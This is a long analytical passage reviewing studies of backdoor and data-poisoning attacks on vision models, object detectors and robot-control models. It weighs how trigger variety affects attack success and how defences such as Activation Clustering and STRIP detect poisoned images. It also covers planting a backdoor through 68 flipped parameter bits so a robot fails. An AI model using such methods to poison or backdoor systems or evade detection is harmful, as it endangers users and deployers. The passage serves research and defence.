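Some defences look for poisoned images that the model represents in similar ways. If varied trigger objects make these representations less alike, the defences should find fewer poisoned images. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on models with fixed physical triggers, all worn on the face: coloured dots, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape and a bandana. In 2022, they tested the same four defences on the six natural triggers from their main experiments. The averages given below for the fixed triggers are simple means of the six published rates.

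| Defence | Fixed objects: range (%) | Fixed objects: average (%) | Natural triggers: average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0–60 | 17 | 16 |
| Activation Clustering | 41–54 | 46 | 9.7 ± 10.8 |
| Spectral Signatures | 41–45 | 43 | 65.0 ± 4.3 |
| STRIP | 11–41 | 31 | 4.0 ± 4.0 |

For Neural Cleanse, the figures are the share of backdoored models that the defence identified. For the other defences, they are the share of poisoned or triggered images that each one caught.

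Activation Clustering sorts training images by the neurons they activate and tries to separate a poisoned group from the clean images. The share of poisoned images it flagged fell from 46 percent with the fixed objects to 9.7 percent in the 2022 experiments. With the fixed objects, though, it also had a false positive rate of 58 to 74 percent. If that is the share of clean images flagged, the method flagged clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones, and the 46 percent doesn't amount to real detection. Scattered triggers could explain the fall, but the method may simply have flagged fewer images of any kind. The 2022 results give no false positive rate to check this.

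STRIP blends each input picture with random clean pictures and checks whether the model's answer changes. A strong trigger still produces the target label after blending. In the 2020 tests, Wenger and colleagues set the defence to flag 5 percent of clean inputs by mistake. If the 2022 tests used the same setting, the 4.0 percent of triggered inputs that STRIP caught is about what chance would give, so detection may really have worsened here, from poor to useless.

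Variety may not have been the reason. The fixed face triggers nearly always worked, while natural triggers often fail even on an unblended picture. A weak trigger is less likely to work after blending, whether it is weak because chairs vary in appearance or because most of the chair is hidden.

Spectral Signatures, which flags images whose internal vectors are statistical outliers, gave the opposite result. It found 65 percent of the poisoned images with natural triggers, compared with 43 percent for fixed objects. Varied triggers might make detection easier here because a poisoned image with an unusual chair would stand out more. But neither set of results includes the number of clean images flagged, so part of the increase may come from flagging more images overall.

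Neural Cleanse examines the model instead of individual images. It searches for a small change that would make the model assign the target label to any image. Its detection rate was almost the same for both kinds of trigger, perhaps because all the triggers were real objects, which small pixel changes don't imitate well. Wenger and colleagues suggest a related reason why Activation Clustering failed on their face triggers. They found correlations between 0.33 and 0.86 in neuron activity for clean and triggered images, and believe that real objects may already be among the features of clean images. This explanation would apply equally to a single pair of sunglasses and to sunglasses in general.

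The two sets of tests also differ in task (faces or objects), attack strength and probably injection rate. The results are mixed on whether varied triggers are harder to detect, since two of the four detection rates fell sharply, one rose and one barely changed.

In 2022 Wenger and colleagues also tested a fifth defence, SentiNet, which uses heat maps of the image regions that influence a model's answer. On average, the heat maps covered at least part of the trigger in 56.9 percent of the pictures, but this varied widely between triggers. This was a best case, because the researchers supplied the triggered pictures and the target label, and judged the maps by eye.

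In a follow-up to the Spectral Signatures test, Wenger and colleagues removed the images that the method had flagged and retrained the models. The method had found 65 percent of the poisoned images, but attack success fell by only 4 percent on average. Of 625 poisoned images, about 220 would remain. If the models needed separate examples of every kind of chair, losing so many should have reduced attack success more. The trigger pictures therefore probably share something that a pretrained network can learn from a couple of hundred examples.

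The result is less reassuring about unusual chairs. A method that flags outliers may have removed the unusual chairs first, leaving mostly ordinary ones. The backdoor's average success rate would then barely change if unusual chairs were rare in the test, or if the backdoor already rarely worked on them.

### Whether the experiments support the footnote

Wenger and colleagues don't explain how their experiments show that instances look consistent. The argument is presumably this:

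1. If the instances of an object did not look fairly consistent, a backdoor with that object as its trigger would fail.
2. Backdoors with everyday objects as triggers succeed in ImageNet and Open Images.
3. So the instances of those objects look fairly consistent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and there is good evidence for a modest version of the claim that the backdoors succeed. Success rates of 58 and 68 percent are far above the rate without a backdoor. The search selected the poisoned images by their labels, and nobody arranged the scenes or removed odd-looking jeans, but the jeans backdoor still worked in both collections and on four networks. This counts against the statement in section 3 of the same paper that a physical backdoor needs careful curation of the poisoned images.

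The weak point is the claim that a backdoor would fail if instances varied. A pretrained network can respond to a feature that very different jeans have in common, and varied examples can even help it cover more of the category. When discussing the sticker, Wenger and colleagues similarly describe the natural datasets as "much less standardized in both their classes and triggers", and are pleased that the backdoors work well anyway. This conflicts with the footnote, where the backdoors' success is supposed to show that the triggers don't vary much.

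The paper doesn't include the measurements needed to tell which reading is right. The researchers didn't compare pictures of the trigger objects, either by eye or in feature space, so the paper doesn't show how much the jeans vary or whether they vary less than the chairs. Measuring this variation for the fifteen ImageNet candidates, and training a backdoor with each, would have shown whether success falls as variation increases.

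How strongly the results support the footnote also depends on what counts as success. If 58 percent is enough, the trigger objects need to be only consistent enough for a backdoor that fails on about two pictures in five. Someone who expects a consistent trigger to work about as often as the sticker should count those failures as evidence against the assumption until they have another explanation. Blur, small objects and wrong labels could each explain some failures, and the averages don't separate their effects from those of differences in design.

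The footnote is also about "all instances of a particular object", and the 68 percent average for Open Images could include kinds of chair that never trigger the backdoor. Reporting success separately for each kind of chair would test this, as would leaving folding chairs out of the poisoned images and then testing the backdoor on them, but Wenger and colleagues did neither. Because their training and test pictures come from the same collections, a backdoor that had learned only the most common chairs could still score reasonably well.

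The search treats every category in the graph as visually consistent. Of the 483 classes in Open Images, only nine passed the filters under any of the centrality measures: wheels, chairs, glasses, jeans, dresses, suits, sunglasses, tyres and houseplants. They passed because they often appear beside other things, which does not show whether the remaining 474 look consistent. Of the nine, only jeans have their own published success rate.

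## Experiments that vary the look of a single trigger

Most experiments that test whether variation weakens a trigger change the position, size, colour or viewing angle of a single mark or object. They use three designs to answer different questions.

In a *mismatch test*, researchers train a model on one version of the trigger and test it on another, such as a mug seen from the front and the same mug seen from above. This shows how far the model's rule extends beyond the version used in training. In *varied training*, the poisoned images contain many versions of the trigger and the test images contain more from the same range. This shows whether a model can learn a trigger that varies. With *separate models*, researchers train and test one model on white mugs and another on black mugs. This shows which colour makes the better trigger, but not whether a model trained on white mugs would respond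 to a black one.

A natural backdoor is mainly a case of varied training, because its poisoned images and test images come from the same collection. But if the trigger is a chair and a test image shows a rare kind of chair that appears in no poisoned image, that image is effectively a mismatch test.

### Changing a mark after training

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, tested whether a backdoor still works when the trigger's position or brightness differs from training. They used CIFAR-10 images with a black and grey square in one corner as the trigger. The backdoor worked every time when the square was in its training position, but moving it by two or three pixels reduced the attack success rate to below 50 percent. Darkening the grey pixels also lowered the rate sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

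A three-pixel shift moves the square by its full width. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the equivalent shift in a photograph 640 pixels wide would be 60 pixels. The square had also been in the same corner in every poisoned image, so nothing in training taught the model to ignore the square's position.

To fix this, Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, filling the space around each shrunken image with black. They then applied the same kinds of change to the test images. The table gives their attack success rates for VGG-19, an older image classifier, with the square and with a symmetrical pattern.

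| Trigger | Poisoned images in training | Test images unchanged (%) | Flipped (%) | Shrunk by 2 pixels (%) | Shrunk by 4 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Fixed | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Square | Randomly changed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Symmetrical pattern | Fixed | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Symmetrical pattern | Randomly changed | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

Varied training removed the problem completely with the square. With the symmetrical pattern, it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by almost 10 points, but by only about 2 on a second network, ResNet-34. Li and colleagues point out that this attack used fewer poisoned images, which makes a varying trigger harder to learn. That fits the earlier estimate that a trigger with more variation needs more examples.

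In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the trigger's intensity, such as its opacity or size. They trained a model at each intensity and tested it at all the others. The table shows part of their results for a white square on handwritten digits, where an intensity of 0 means no trigger and 1 is the maximum. A model unaffected by the trigger would score about 10 percent.

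| Intensity in training | Attack success at test intensity 0.1 (%) | At 0.2 (%) | At 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 63.6 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| 0.3 | 29.1 | 94.8 | 98.9 |
| 0.4 | 14.4 | 91.4 | 99.1 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 43.5 | 97.9 |

Mismatch is much less harmful when the trigger is more visible in testing than in training. A model trained at 0.2 did very well when tested at 0.4, but one trained at 0.5 failed on most images at 0.2. When the square was at 0.1 in training, it was too faint for the model to learn much.

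The theory by Flynn and colleagues predicts this pattern. For a linear model trained with squared error, they derive the weight that the model gives to the trigger's direction when the training trigger has strength $\alpha$:

$$w(\alpha) \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

The positive constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the data, the training settings and the share of poisoned images. The weight is greatest at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$. If $A = B = 1$ and $C = 4$, the weight peaks at 0.25 when the training trigger has a strength of 0.5. At a strength of 2 the weight is 0.12, so a weak trigger at test time has about half the effect it would have after training at 0.5.

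Lin and colleagues also trained models on more than one trigger opacity. On CIFAR-10, the best model trained at a single opacity had an attack success rate of only 10.61 percent at its worst test opacity. Training on a mixture of full and 10 percent opacity raised the worst result to 92.77 percent. Two opacities from opposite ends of the range were therefore enough for the attack to work at those in between. The same might be true of objects that vary along a range, such as denim in different shades, but it might not be true of objects that come in distinct kinds, such as chairs.

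Size gives similar results in object detectors, which are models that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing attack that makes objects disappear from a detector's output. The attack was originally trained and tested with a trigger of one fixed size. Scaling the trigger to the size of each object lowered the attack success rate by 19 to 24 points across three detectors. After training with random sizes, the same scaling raised the rate by 0.3 to 2.2 points. On the original fixed-size test, training with random sizes lowered the success rate by at most 3 points, and for one detector raised it from 51 to 78 percent.

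A larger trigger isn't always easier for a model to recognise. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a patch 50 pixels wide that replaced part of the picture. The backdoor worked 87 percent of the time at that size, about 70 percent at 100 pixels, and less than 10 percent at 10 pixels. Unlike making a patch more opaque, enlarging it also stretches its pattern, so the model has to recognise a pattern that is somewhat different as well as larger.

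### The same object in many photographs

Photographs of a real object vary without any editing. For a 2020 face study, Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of volunteers with and without the trigger objects, indoors and outdoors and against various backgrounds. They split the trigger photographs at random between training and testing, so the model was trained on varied photographs of the same objects used in testing. At an injection rate of 0.25, the attack success rates were as follows.

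| Trigger | VGG16 (%) | DenseNet (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |

The paper states that every trigger exceeded 90 percent except the earrings, which did worse mainly because they were off the face, but white tape on DenseNet also fell short of that level. Otherwise the backdoors worked well despite changes in light, background and wearer, although the same ten people appeared in the training and test photographs. In a small further test, the researchers filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting with a different phone, and the backdoor worked on 95 percent of the stills.

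These rates are far above the averages of 58 and 68 percent for natural triggers, so ordinary changes in how a photograph is taken are unlikely to explain most of the natural triggers' failures, at least when the trigger is as easy to see as a bandana on a face. The comparison is loose, since a natural trigger may be small or half hidden. But a partly visible trigger can still work, as a vase did in *BEAT* (2025), which planted a backdoor in an agent that chooses actions from what it sees. The evidence for this is a set of example scenes, not a success rate.

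Wenger and colleagues also ran mismatch tests by adding increasing amounts of blur, compression or random noise to only the test photographs. The sunglasses and bandana backdoors kept working even when the damage had noticeably reduced clean accuracy. For some of the smaller triggers, attack success and clean accuracy fell roughly together, which suggests that the damage obscured the whole picture and not the trigger in particular. This is some evidence against blur as an explanation for weak fence triggers, but the triggers in these tests were worn on faces that filled much of the picture, while a fence trigger is a thin wire mesh behind an animal.

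In another mismatch test, they pasted pictures of the sunglasses and bandana onto clean photographs and trained models on the edited images. Photographs of people wearing the real objects then set off the backdoor about as often as other edited images did. The pasted pictures showed the same objects that the volunteers wore, so the test changed how the trigger got into the image but not its design.

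Switching from edited to real triggers can reduce an attack's success much more. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on images of traffic signs with a blue square edited in, then tested them on photographs of signs with real triggers. The success rate of their own attack for making detectors mislabel signs fell from 92–98 percent on edited images to 68–90 percent on the photographs. The success rate of the version for making detectors miss signs fell from 93–98 percent to 60–85 percent. The photographs came from another dataset, though, so unfamiliar signs and scenes may explain some of the drop. *BadCLIP++* (2026) likewise reports that several older attacks with printed stickers weakened sharply when the sticker was turned or off-centre, but it bases this on example pictures and compares those attacks with its own.

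### A mug from many angles

The trigger in *DETOUR* is a mug. Liu and colleagues photographed it from several sides and used all these views in training, at various sizes and positions. For testing, they placed the mug at points across each picture, choosing a view at random each time, and averaged the attack success rate over the positions. They did this for six kinds of attack, including ones that make the model mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that aren't there.

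The six attacks succeeded 91.35 percent of the time on average when the mug was 50 pixels wide in pictures 640 pixels wide, and 87.35 percent of the time when it was 70 pixels wide. At 50 pixels, the success rates of individual attacks ranged from 79 to almost 100 percent. For comparison, a patch trained in one corner worked 94 percent of the time in that corner, but only 21 percent of the time on average across the picture.

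The comparison shows that varied training helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from varying the views. The patch had a fixed appearance, size and position, while all three varied for the mug. Position alone could explain most of the difference, because the patch worked well when it appeared in its usual corner.

Liu and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the mug can set off the backdoor from any angle. The random views in the test came from the same collection of photographs as those in training, and the paper doesn't report success rates by angle, so the backdoor might fail for views from below without lowering the average much. A test of new angles would have to exclude some views from training and use only those. The researchers also represented distance by resizing a pasted picture, which leaves out the blur and changes in light of a real mug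 across a room.

### Two studies of colour

Two studies from 2026 changed the trigger's colour but kept its shape the same, and both used separate models. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) attacked a classifier that labels hair in portraits as black, blond, brown or grey. They used an image-editing model to add a black or white mask, or black or white sunglasses, to the same photographs. The attack made the classifier label black hair as blond, or blond hair as black.

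| Object | Target label | Attack success with black object (%) | With white object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Blond | 84.7 ± 11.1 | 91.7 ± 2.1 |
| Mask | Black | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 4.2 |
| Sunglasses | Blond | 87.9 ± 4.4 | 94.1 ± 2.3 |
| Sunglasses | Black | 96.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 |

White objects worked better as triggers when the target label was "blond", and black ones when it was "black". The difference for masks with the target label "blond" is smaller than the spread of the black-mask results, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the same pattern appeared in all four comparisons, and again in all four when the researchers added a defence and a stronger version of the attack.

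Dunnett and colleagues compared square triggers in five colourings on traffic signs, using two detectors, FCOS and DINO (unrelated to the image encoder of the same name). They conclude that the trigger's appearance has minimal effect.

| Attack and detector | Blue (%) | Green (%) | Red (%) | Yellow (%) | Multicoloured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, FCOS | 93.1 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
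| Wrong label, DINO | 90.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| Disappearance, FCOS | 83.7 | 96.3 | 93.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| Disappearance, DINO | 92.3 | 99.4 | 97.6 | 95.5 | 96.0 |

"Minimal" seems too strong. Blue did worst in every row, and for disappearance with FCOS it was almost 13 points behind green and yellow, whereas the largest gap in the first hair-colour table is under 9 points. If colour made no difference, the chance that the same colour would come last in all four rows is about 1 in 125. However, the table doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, and blue was the standard trigger in the main experiments, so its models may have differed in some other way. The other colours were within about 4 points of one another in each row.

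The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The remaining disagreement probably comes from the tasks. A hair-colour classifier has to use light and dark areas around a face, so a white mask may push a picture towards "blond". Herath and colleagues report results only for backdoored models, so it is unclear how often a white mask would have this effect without a backdoor. A green square has no such connection with a particular traffic sign, and when the aim is to make the sign disappear, there is no target class for the square to resemble.

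The attacks also differed in strength. Herath and colleagues used *federated learning*, in which several participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. Two of the ten participants were malicious, and about 6 percent of all training images were poisoned. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned half the images in their standard setting and added a penalty to the training objective that directly suppressed the correct label. A stronger attack makes colour matter less, because almost any trigger will succeed.

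The two studies suggest a reason why success could be uneven within a category even if the model recognised every member. If the target label were a dark object, black chairs might work better than white ones because they already resemble the target a little. Neither study tested a black-mask backdoor with a white mask, so they can't show whether mixed colours would prevent a category from working as one trigger.

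### From one object to a category

In these experiments, variation in the trigger's look did little to weaken the backdoor when the poisoned images covered that variation. This is encouraging for natural triggers, whose poisoned images show many different instances, but the versions in each test closely resembled ones the model had trained on, and they all came from one mark or object. Pretraining on ordinary photographs also teaches a network to recognize things despite changes in light, distance and angle, because these affect pictures of everything, but it does much less to teach the network to treat a throne and a folding chair as the same thing.

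The failures are just as hard to generalize to object categories. A square trigger that stops working after a small shift never varied during training, so its failure is no basis for estimating how often an unfamiliar chair would trigger the backdoor in a model trained on hundreds of other chairs.

A model can also learn a narrower trigger than the object's name suggests. *FlowHijack* (2026) used an upside-down cup to trigger a backdoor in a model that controls a robot. The backdoor worked more than 95 percent of the time with the cup at half to twice its original size. The paper concludes that the model had learned the upside-down position specifically, and that a cup standing normally would not trigger the backdoor.

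In the supplement to their face study, Wenger and colleagues took models trained with one pair of sunglasses as the trigger and tested them on 15 other pairs. Only one of the 15 ever set off the backdoor. They suspected this was because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in the clean photographs. These photographs were correctly labeled, so the model had to learn that glasses in general were not the trigger. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

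The poisoned photographs still showed a single pair of sunglasses, so a trigger can extend to a whole category without any variety in the poisoned set. Whether it does depends on the clean images. In the new models, 26 other accessories, including scarves, headbands and jewellery, also set off the backdoor more often, at an average rate of more than 50 percent, up from about 20 percent. The models therefore had not learned exactly "sunglasses", and may have learned something closer to "an object on or near the face".

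The bandana backdoor was similarly broad, and more than half of the 26 accessories set it off over 50 percent of the time. Wenger and colleagues then added correctly labelled photographs of people wearing five other bandanas, which greatly reduced the false alarms but didn't eliminate them. Clean photographs with an unlabelled chair could also reduce false alarms in a natural dataset.

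## Experiments in which the trigger is a kind of object

The most direct test of a category trigger would be to poison pictures of some chairs, keep other chairs out of training, and report the attack success rate on the chairs left out. The sunglasses test by Wenger and colleagues comes close, but its poisoned images showed only one pair. Other experiments used varied triggers in training and a new object at test time. Most took the training objects from an image generator, and it is often unclear how many different real objects they used in the test.

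### Hats, tennis balls and eyeglasses

Khaddaj and colleagues used hats as a trigger for an ImageNet classifier. They generated pictures of hats with 3D rendering software and pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures, which kept their correct label. After training, pasting a hat onto a picture of something else made the model more likely to label the picture "cat". This mildly supports category triggers. The researchers wanted to show that a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature of the data and did not set out to compare familiar hats with new ones, and the hats in training and testing came from the same software.

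They also found triggers in unpoisoned models. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make an ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball". They cite a similar result for CIFAR-10, where antlers make a model more likely to predict "deer".

In both cases the model must have generalized from the balls or antlers in its training pictures, as any working classifier does. But tennis balls are an easy category because they have one standard size and are usually the same colour. "Tennis ball" is also arguably a correct answer for a picture that contains one, whereas a natural backdoor has to connect the trigger to an unrelated label.

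A face recognition experiment is a better example of one kind of object substituting for another. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise ten volunteers. One volunteer wore black eyeglasses in most of the training pictures, and nobody wore sunglasses in any of them. When a volunteer who normally wore nothing on the face put on sunglasses, ResNet-50 mistook that person for the eyeglass wearer in 26 percent of the pictures, and VGG16 did so in 16 percent. Adding 12 correctly labelled pictures of the eyeglass wearer in sunglasses to the training set raised these rates to 75 and 55 percent.

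The eyeglasses seem to have contributed a good deal to the success rate. In a run with 23 added pictures, the rate was 62 percent. Dao and colleagues then removed the 34 pictures of the eyeglass wearer that were closest in feature space to the other volunteer in sunglasses, and retrained the model. The success rate fell to 6 percent, lower than before they added any sunglasses. Since only 23 pictures had been added, at least 11 of the 34 must have been original pictures, presumably with eyeglasses. When 34 of the person's pictures were removed at random instead, the rate was 70 percent.

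Adding sunglasses pictures in this way had no effect with ResNet-50 and four other pairs of volunteers. Eyeglasses may not be the only cause, since one pair with a different target person reached 42 percent on VGG16. Dao and colleagues also point out that sunglasses hide the eyes, which makes the wearer harder for a model to identify. Some of the original 26 percent may therefore be ordinary misrecognition. Still, the removal test suggests that a model can learn part of a trigger from a related category, without any examples of the trigger itself.

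### Generated basketballs and a real one

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) attacked object detectors so that a trigger would either flood the output with false detections or make all the objects disappear. They trained YOLOv5 with several fixed triggers, including a chessboard pattern and a single picture of a basketball. For comparison, they had an image generator add a slightly different basketball to each poisoned image.

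They then tested the backdoors with physical triggers, including a real basketball for the model trained on generated basketballs. The camera angle ranged from 15 to 165 degrees and the distance from 1 to 5 metres. They divided each range into five zones and took 100 consecutive video frames in each zone. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Trigger in training | What varied in the test | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 | Zone 4 | Zone 5 | Average |
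|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One basketball picture | Angle | 15 | 55 | 95 | 60 | 14 | 48 |
| Varied basketballs | Angle | 58 | 85 | 92 | 86 | 60 | 76 |
| One basketball picture | Distance | 54 | 90 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Varied basketballs | Distance | 54 | 96 | 98 | 87 | 41 | 75 |

The other fixed patterns averaged between 27 and 52 percent. The single picture worked about as well as the varied ones from straight ahead, so variety helped mainly at unusual angles and longer distances. This matches the earlier results for marks and single objects. The new finding is that a backdoor trained entirely on generated balls worked with a real ball.

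Basketballs, however, are made to a standard, so they differ from one another much less than chairs do, and Zhang and colleagues describe the generated ones as "subtly varied". Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so 100 of them are much weaker evidence than 100 separate photographs. The comparison with fixed patterns may also make the varied balls look more effective than they are. By default, the fixed patterns were half transparent in the training images, while the generated balls presumably were not, and a solid object at test time would match a half-transparent trigger less closely than a solid one.

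### Generated flowers, food and glasses

Less standardized objects give a harder test. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an image-editing model a short phrase, such as "red flower", and had it add the object to each picture they wanted to poison. Each poisoned image therefore had its own flower, with a shape, size and position that suited the scene. A second model checked that the object was present and looked natural.

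The researchers used red flowers and dog harnesses as triggers in a dataset of 15 dog breeds, and nuts and strawberries in a dataset of 11 kinds of food. At an injection rate of 5 percent, the training images would have contained at most about 1,000 generated flowers or harnesses, and about 830 generated examples of each trigger food. They tested the backdoors on other generated objects and on 100 photographs of each real object. The table below gives the attack success rates for ResNet-18, with one column for each injection rate.

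| Trigger | Generated objects, 5% | Real objects, 5% | Real objects, 10% | Real objects, 20% | Real objects, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower | 96 | 65 | 79 | 83 | 89 |
| Harness | 90 | 61 | 70 | 79 | 83 |
| Nuts | 94 | 60 | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| Strawberry | 91 | 62 | 69 | 72 | 83 |

The test pictures contained different generated flowers from those in training, but the backdoor still worked on 96 percent of them. A fixed black-and-white patch worked almost every time at the same injection rate. The success rates for generated objects were only 4 to 10 percentage points lower, so the objects' variety can't have reduced the success rate much.

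At an injection rate of 5 percent, real objects succeeded as triggers about 30 percentage points less often than generated ones. With 100 photographs per trigger, chance could shift each success rate by roughly 10 points, but it couldn't explain a drop of this size in all four triggers.

The cause is probably that the real flowers looked different from the generated ones, or that the new photographs differed in other ways, such as the dogs and rooms they showed. The camera is probably not the main cause, because when Wang and colleagues printed the generated pictures and photographed the prints, the flower trigger worked 98 percent of the time and the nut trigger 93 percent. This result also makes it less likely that the model had learned to recognise faint traces of the editing software, since printing and rephotographing would probably have destroyed them.

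Averaged over the four triggers, success with real objects rose from 62 percent at an injection rate of 5 percent to 84 percent at 30 percent. At a 20 percent injection rate, the average was 79 percent, compared with 58 and 68 percent for the natural backdoors of 2022. The rise is consistent with the idea that varied triggers need more examples, but a growing bias towards the target label could explain part of it. The published results include no matching photographs without the real objects to rule this out. It is also unclear how many different harnesses, for example, the 100 photographs show, so the backdoor may work on some and fail on others.

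The same paper has a more controlled comparison, in which the trigger for a face verification model was a pair of green glasses. One version of the attack blended the same picture of glasses into all the poisoned faces, and another used glasses that a generator drew separately for each face. Both worked on 91 percent of edited test pictures. When people wore real green glasses, the version trained on one picture worked 63 percent of the time and the version trained on generated glasses 81 percent. Variety in the poisoned images evidently did not lower the success rate on edited pictures, and it may have raised the rate considerably with real glasses. It may not explain the whole difference, because the single picture was also partly transparent.

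Wang and colleagues argue that when the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, the model learns a backdoor that requires the trigger to stay the same. They argue that varied triggers succeed because the model learns the features they share. This is almost the opposite of the 2022 footnote, which treats the success of a trigger as a sign that its instances look alike.

The paper also shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on things other than the trigger object. With real lemons as the trigger and 10 percent of the images poisoned, an attack meant to make a detector miss the objects in a scene worked 98 percent of the time, while one meant to make it label everything as an aeroplane worked only 70 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that mislabelling is harder because the model can learn it only from the relatively few boxes that closely match an object. A natural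 trigger with a 68 percent success rate could likewise have instances as recognisable as these lemons.

### Smiles and racing stripes

Some triggers are attributes that many different objects can share. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, describe earlier work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that used green cars and cars with racing stripes. The attackers picked photographs that already had these features and gave them the target label. Such an attack resembles a natural backdoor because the poisoned images can show many different cars, as long as they share the paint or the stripes. According to Wang and colleagues, its main limitation is that the original dataset determines the number and variety of suitable photographs.

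Han and colleagues used broad smiles and young faces as triggers to backdoor a model that distinguishes real photographs of faces from generated ones. The backdoor made the model classify generated faces as real. They report success rates above 99 percent with less than 3 percent of the training data poisoned, even though smiles vary from person to person.

The smiles were still fairly consistent in how they were made. Image generators represent each face as a list of numbers, and the researchers made every smile by shifting those numbers in the same direction. The test faces came from the same process, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would react to smiles in ordinary photographs.

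Han and colleagues' experiment with smiles does support the condition that clean images should rarely have the trigger's feature. They measured each smile by the share of the face that the mouth takes up, which was below 2.5 percent in most clean images. The poisoned images had larger smiles, and the more these exceeded the usual range, the better the attack worked and the fewer mistakes the model made on faces without the trigger. Smiles vary continuously, so the attacker could choose extreme ones, which isn't possible with chairs that are already in the photographs.

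### Changing the colour of a mug

Some robots are controlled by models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *BadVLA* (2025) used a mug as the trigger and made such a model fail 93 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. *TrustVLA* (2026), which tests a defence, found that this attack remained highly effective when the trigger's appearance, size or location changed. Neither result shows how the attack's success rate changes when a different mug replaces the original.

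In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried mugs of seven colours. They planted the backdoor without training, by changing 68 bits in the model's stored parameters. They chose bits that made one part of the model respond to a red mug and little else. To find them, they used 300 groups of pictures, each containing 24 pictures with the red mug and 63 with only other objects, some of which could share its colour or shape.

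The backdoor was meant to make the robot fail whenever the red mug was in view. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed, with a range because the researchers tested the mugs at several rotations.

| Mug colour | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Red (the trigger), unrotated | 0 |
| Orange | 65–83 |
| Purple | 81–94 |
| Yellow | 92–98 |
| Green | 94–98 |
| Blue | 95–99 |
| Cyan | 97–99 |

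The robot failed most often with orange and purple mugs, the colours closest to red, so the backdoor seems to weaken gradually as the colour changes. It had almost no effect with green, blue and cyan mugs, although they had the same shape. If the intended trigger had been "any mug", this attack would have failed on most of them.

But Zhao and colleagues chose the bits to produce a narrow trigger. A model with a natural backdoor trains on objects of many colours that all carry the target label, so training favours ignoring colour. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can distinguish instances of a category when the attack is designed for that, but it doesn't show that a backdoor will do so by default.

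### When other objects set off the backdoor

A model that responds to new chairs may also respond to stools. Dao and colleagues tested for this kind of error in their face dataset, which has seven triggers, including sunglasses, hats and a fake beard. They took 8,104 extra photographs of ten other objects and used three of these objects as look-alikes for each trigger. Some were variants of the trigger, such as hats of another shape or headbands of another colour, and others were different objects worn in a similar place.

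The main attack left the training labels correct and hid the trigger's features in faint changes to pictures of the target person. It was meant to work only when one particular person, other than the target, wore the real trigger. The experiments measured how often look-alike objects set off the attack when that person wore them, and how often the real trigger set it off when anyone else wore it.

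| Trigger | Intended use (%) | Look-alikes on the intended wearer (%) | Real trigger on other people (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 98.7 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 99.9 |
| Sunglasses | 97.5 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 99.3 |

Look-alikes set off the fake-beard backdoor about half the time and the sunglasses backdoor hardly ever. This difference doesn't show that beards are the less selective trigger, because the look-alikes for sunglasses included headbands, which are easy to tell apart from sunglasses, and Dao and colleagues warn that their choice of objects was subjective. The low rate for sunglasses is therefore little evidence of how the model would react to a different pair of sunglasses.

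If a backdoor responds to a hat of a different shape, that is a false alarm when the trigger is one particular hat, but a success when the trigger is any hat. A response to a headband is a false alarm in both cases. When the trigger is a category, an overall response rate for look-alikes therefore mixes successes with false alarms.

Dao and colleagues reduced one of the two errors by changing the attack to account for other people wearing the trigger. The real trigger's success rate for these people fell from 12.5 to 3.9 percent with the beard and from 13.9 to 2.5 percent with sunglasses. The look-alike rates barely changed, and the researchers point out that an attacker can't anticipate every similar object.

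Clean accuracy did not reveal the problem. The fake-beard model scored 99.9 percent because its clean test images showed people without any of the accessories. If a share $q$ of ordinary pictures contains a look-alike and a share $f$ of those sets off the backdoor, clean accuracy falls by about $q \times f$. For example, if 1 percent of pictures contain look-alikes and half of those set off the backdoor, accuracy falls by only about 0.5 percentage points.

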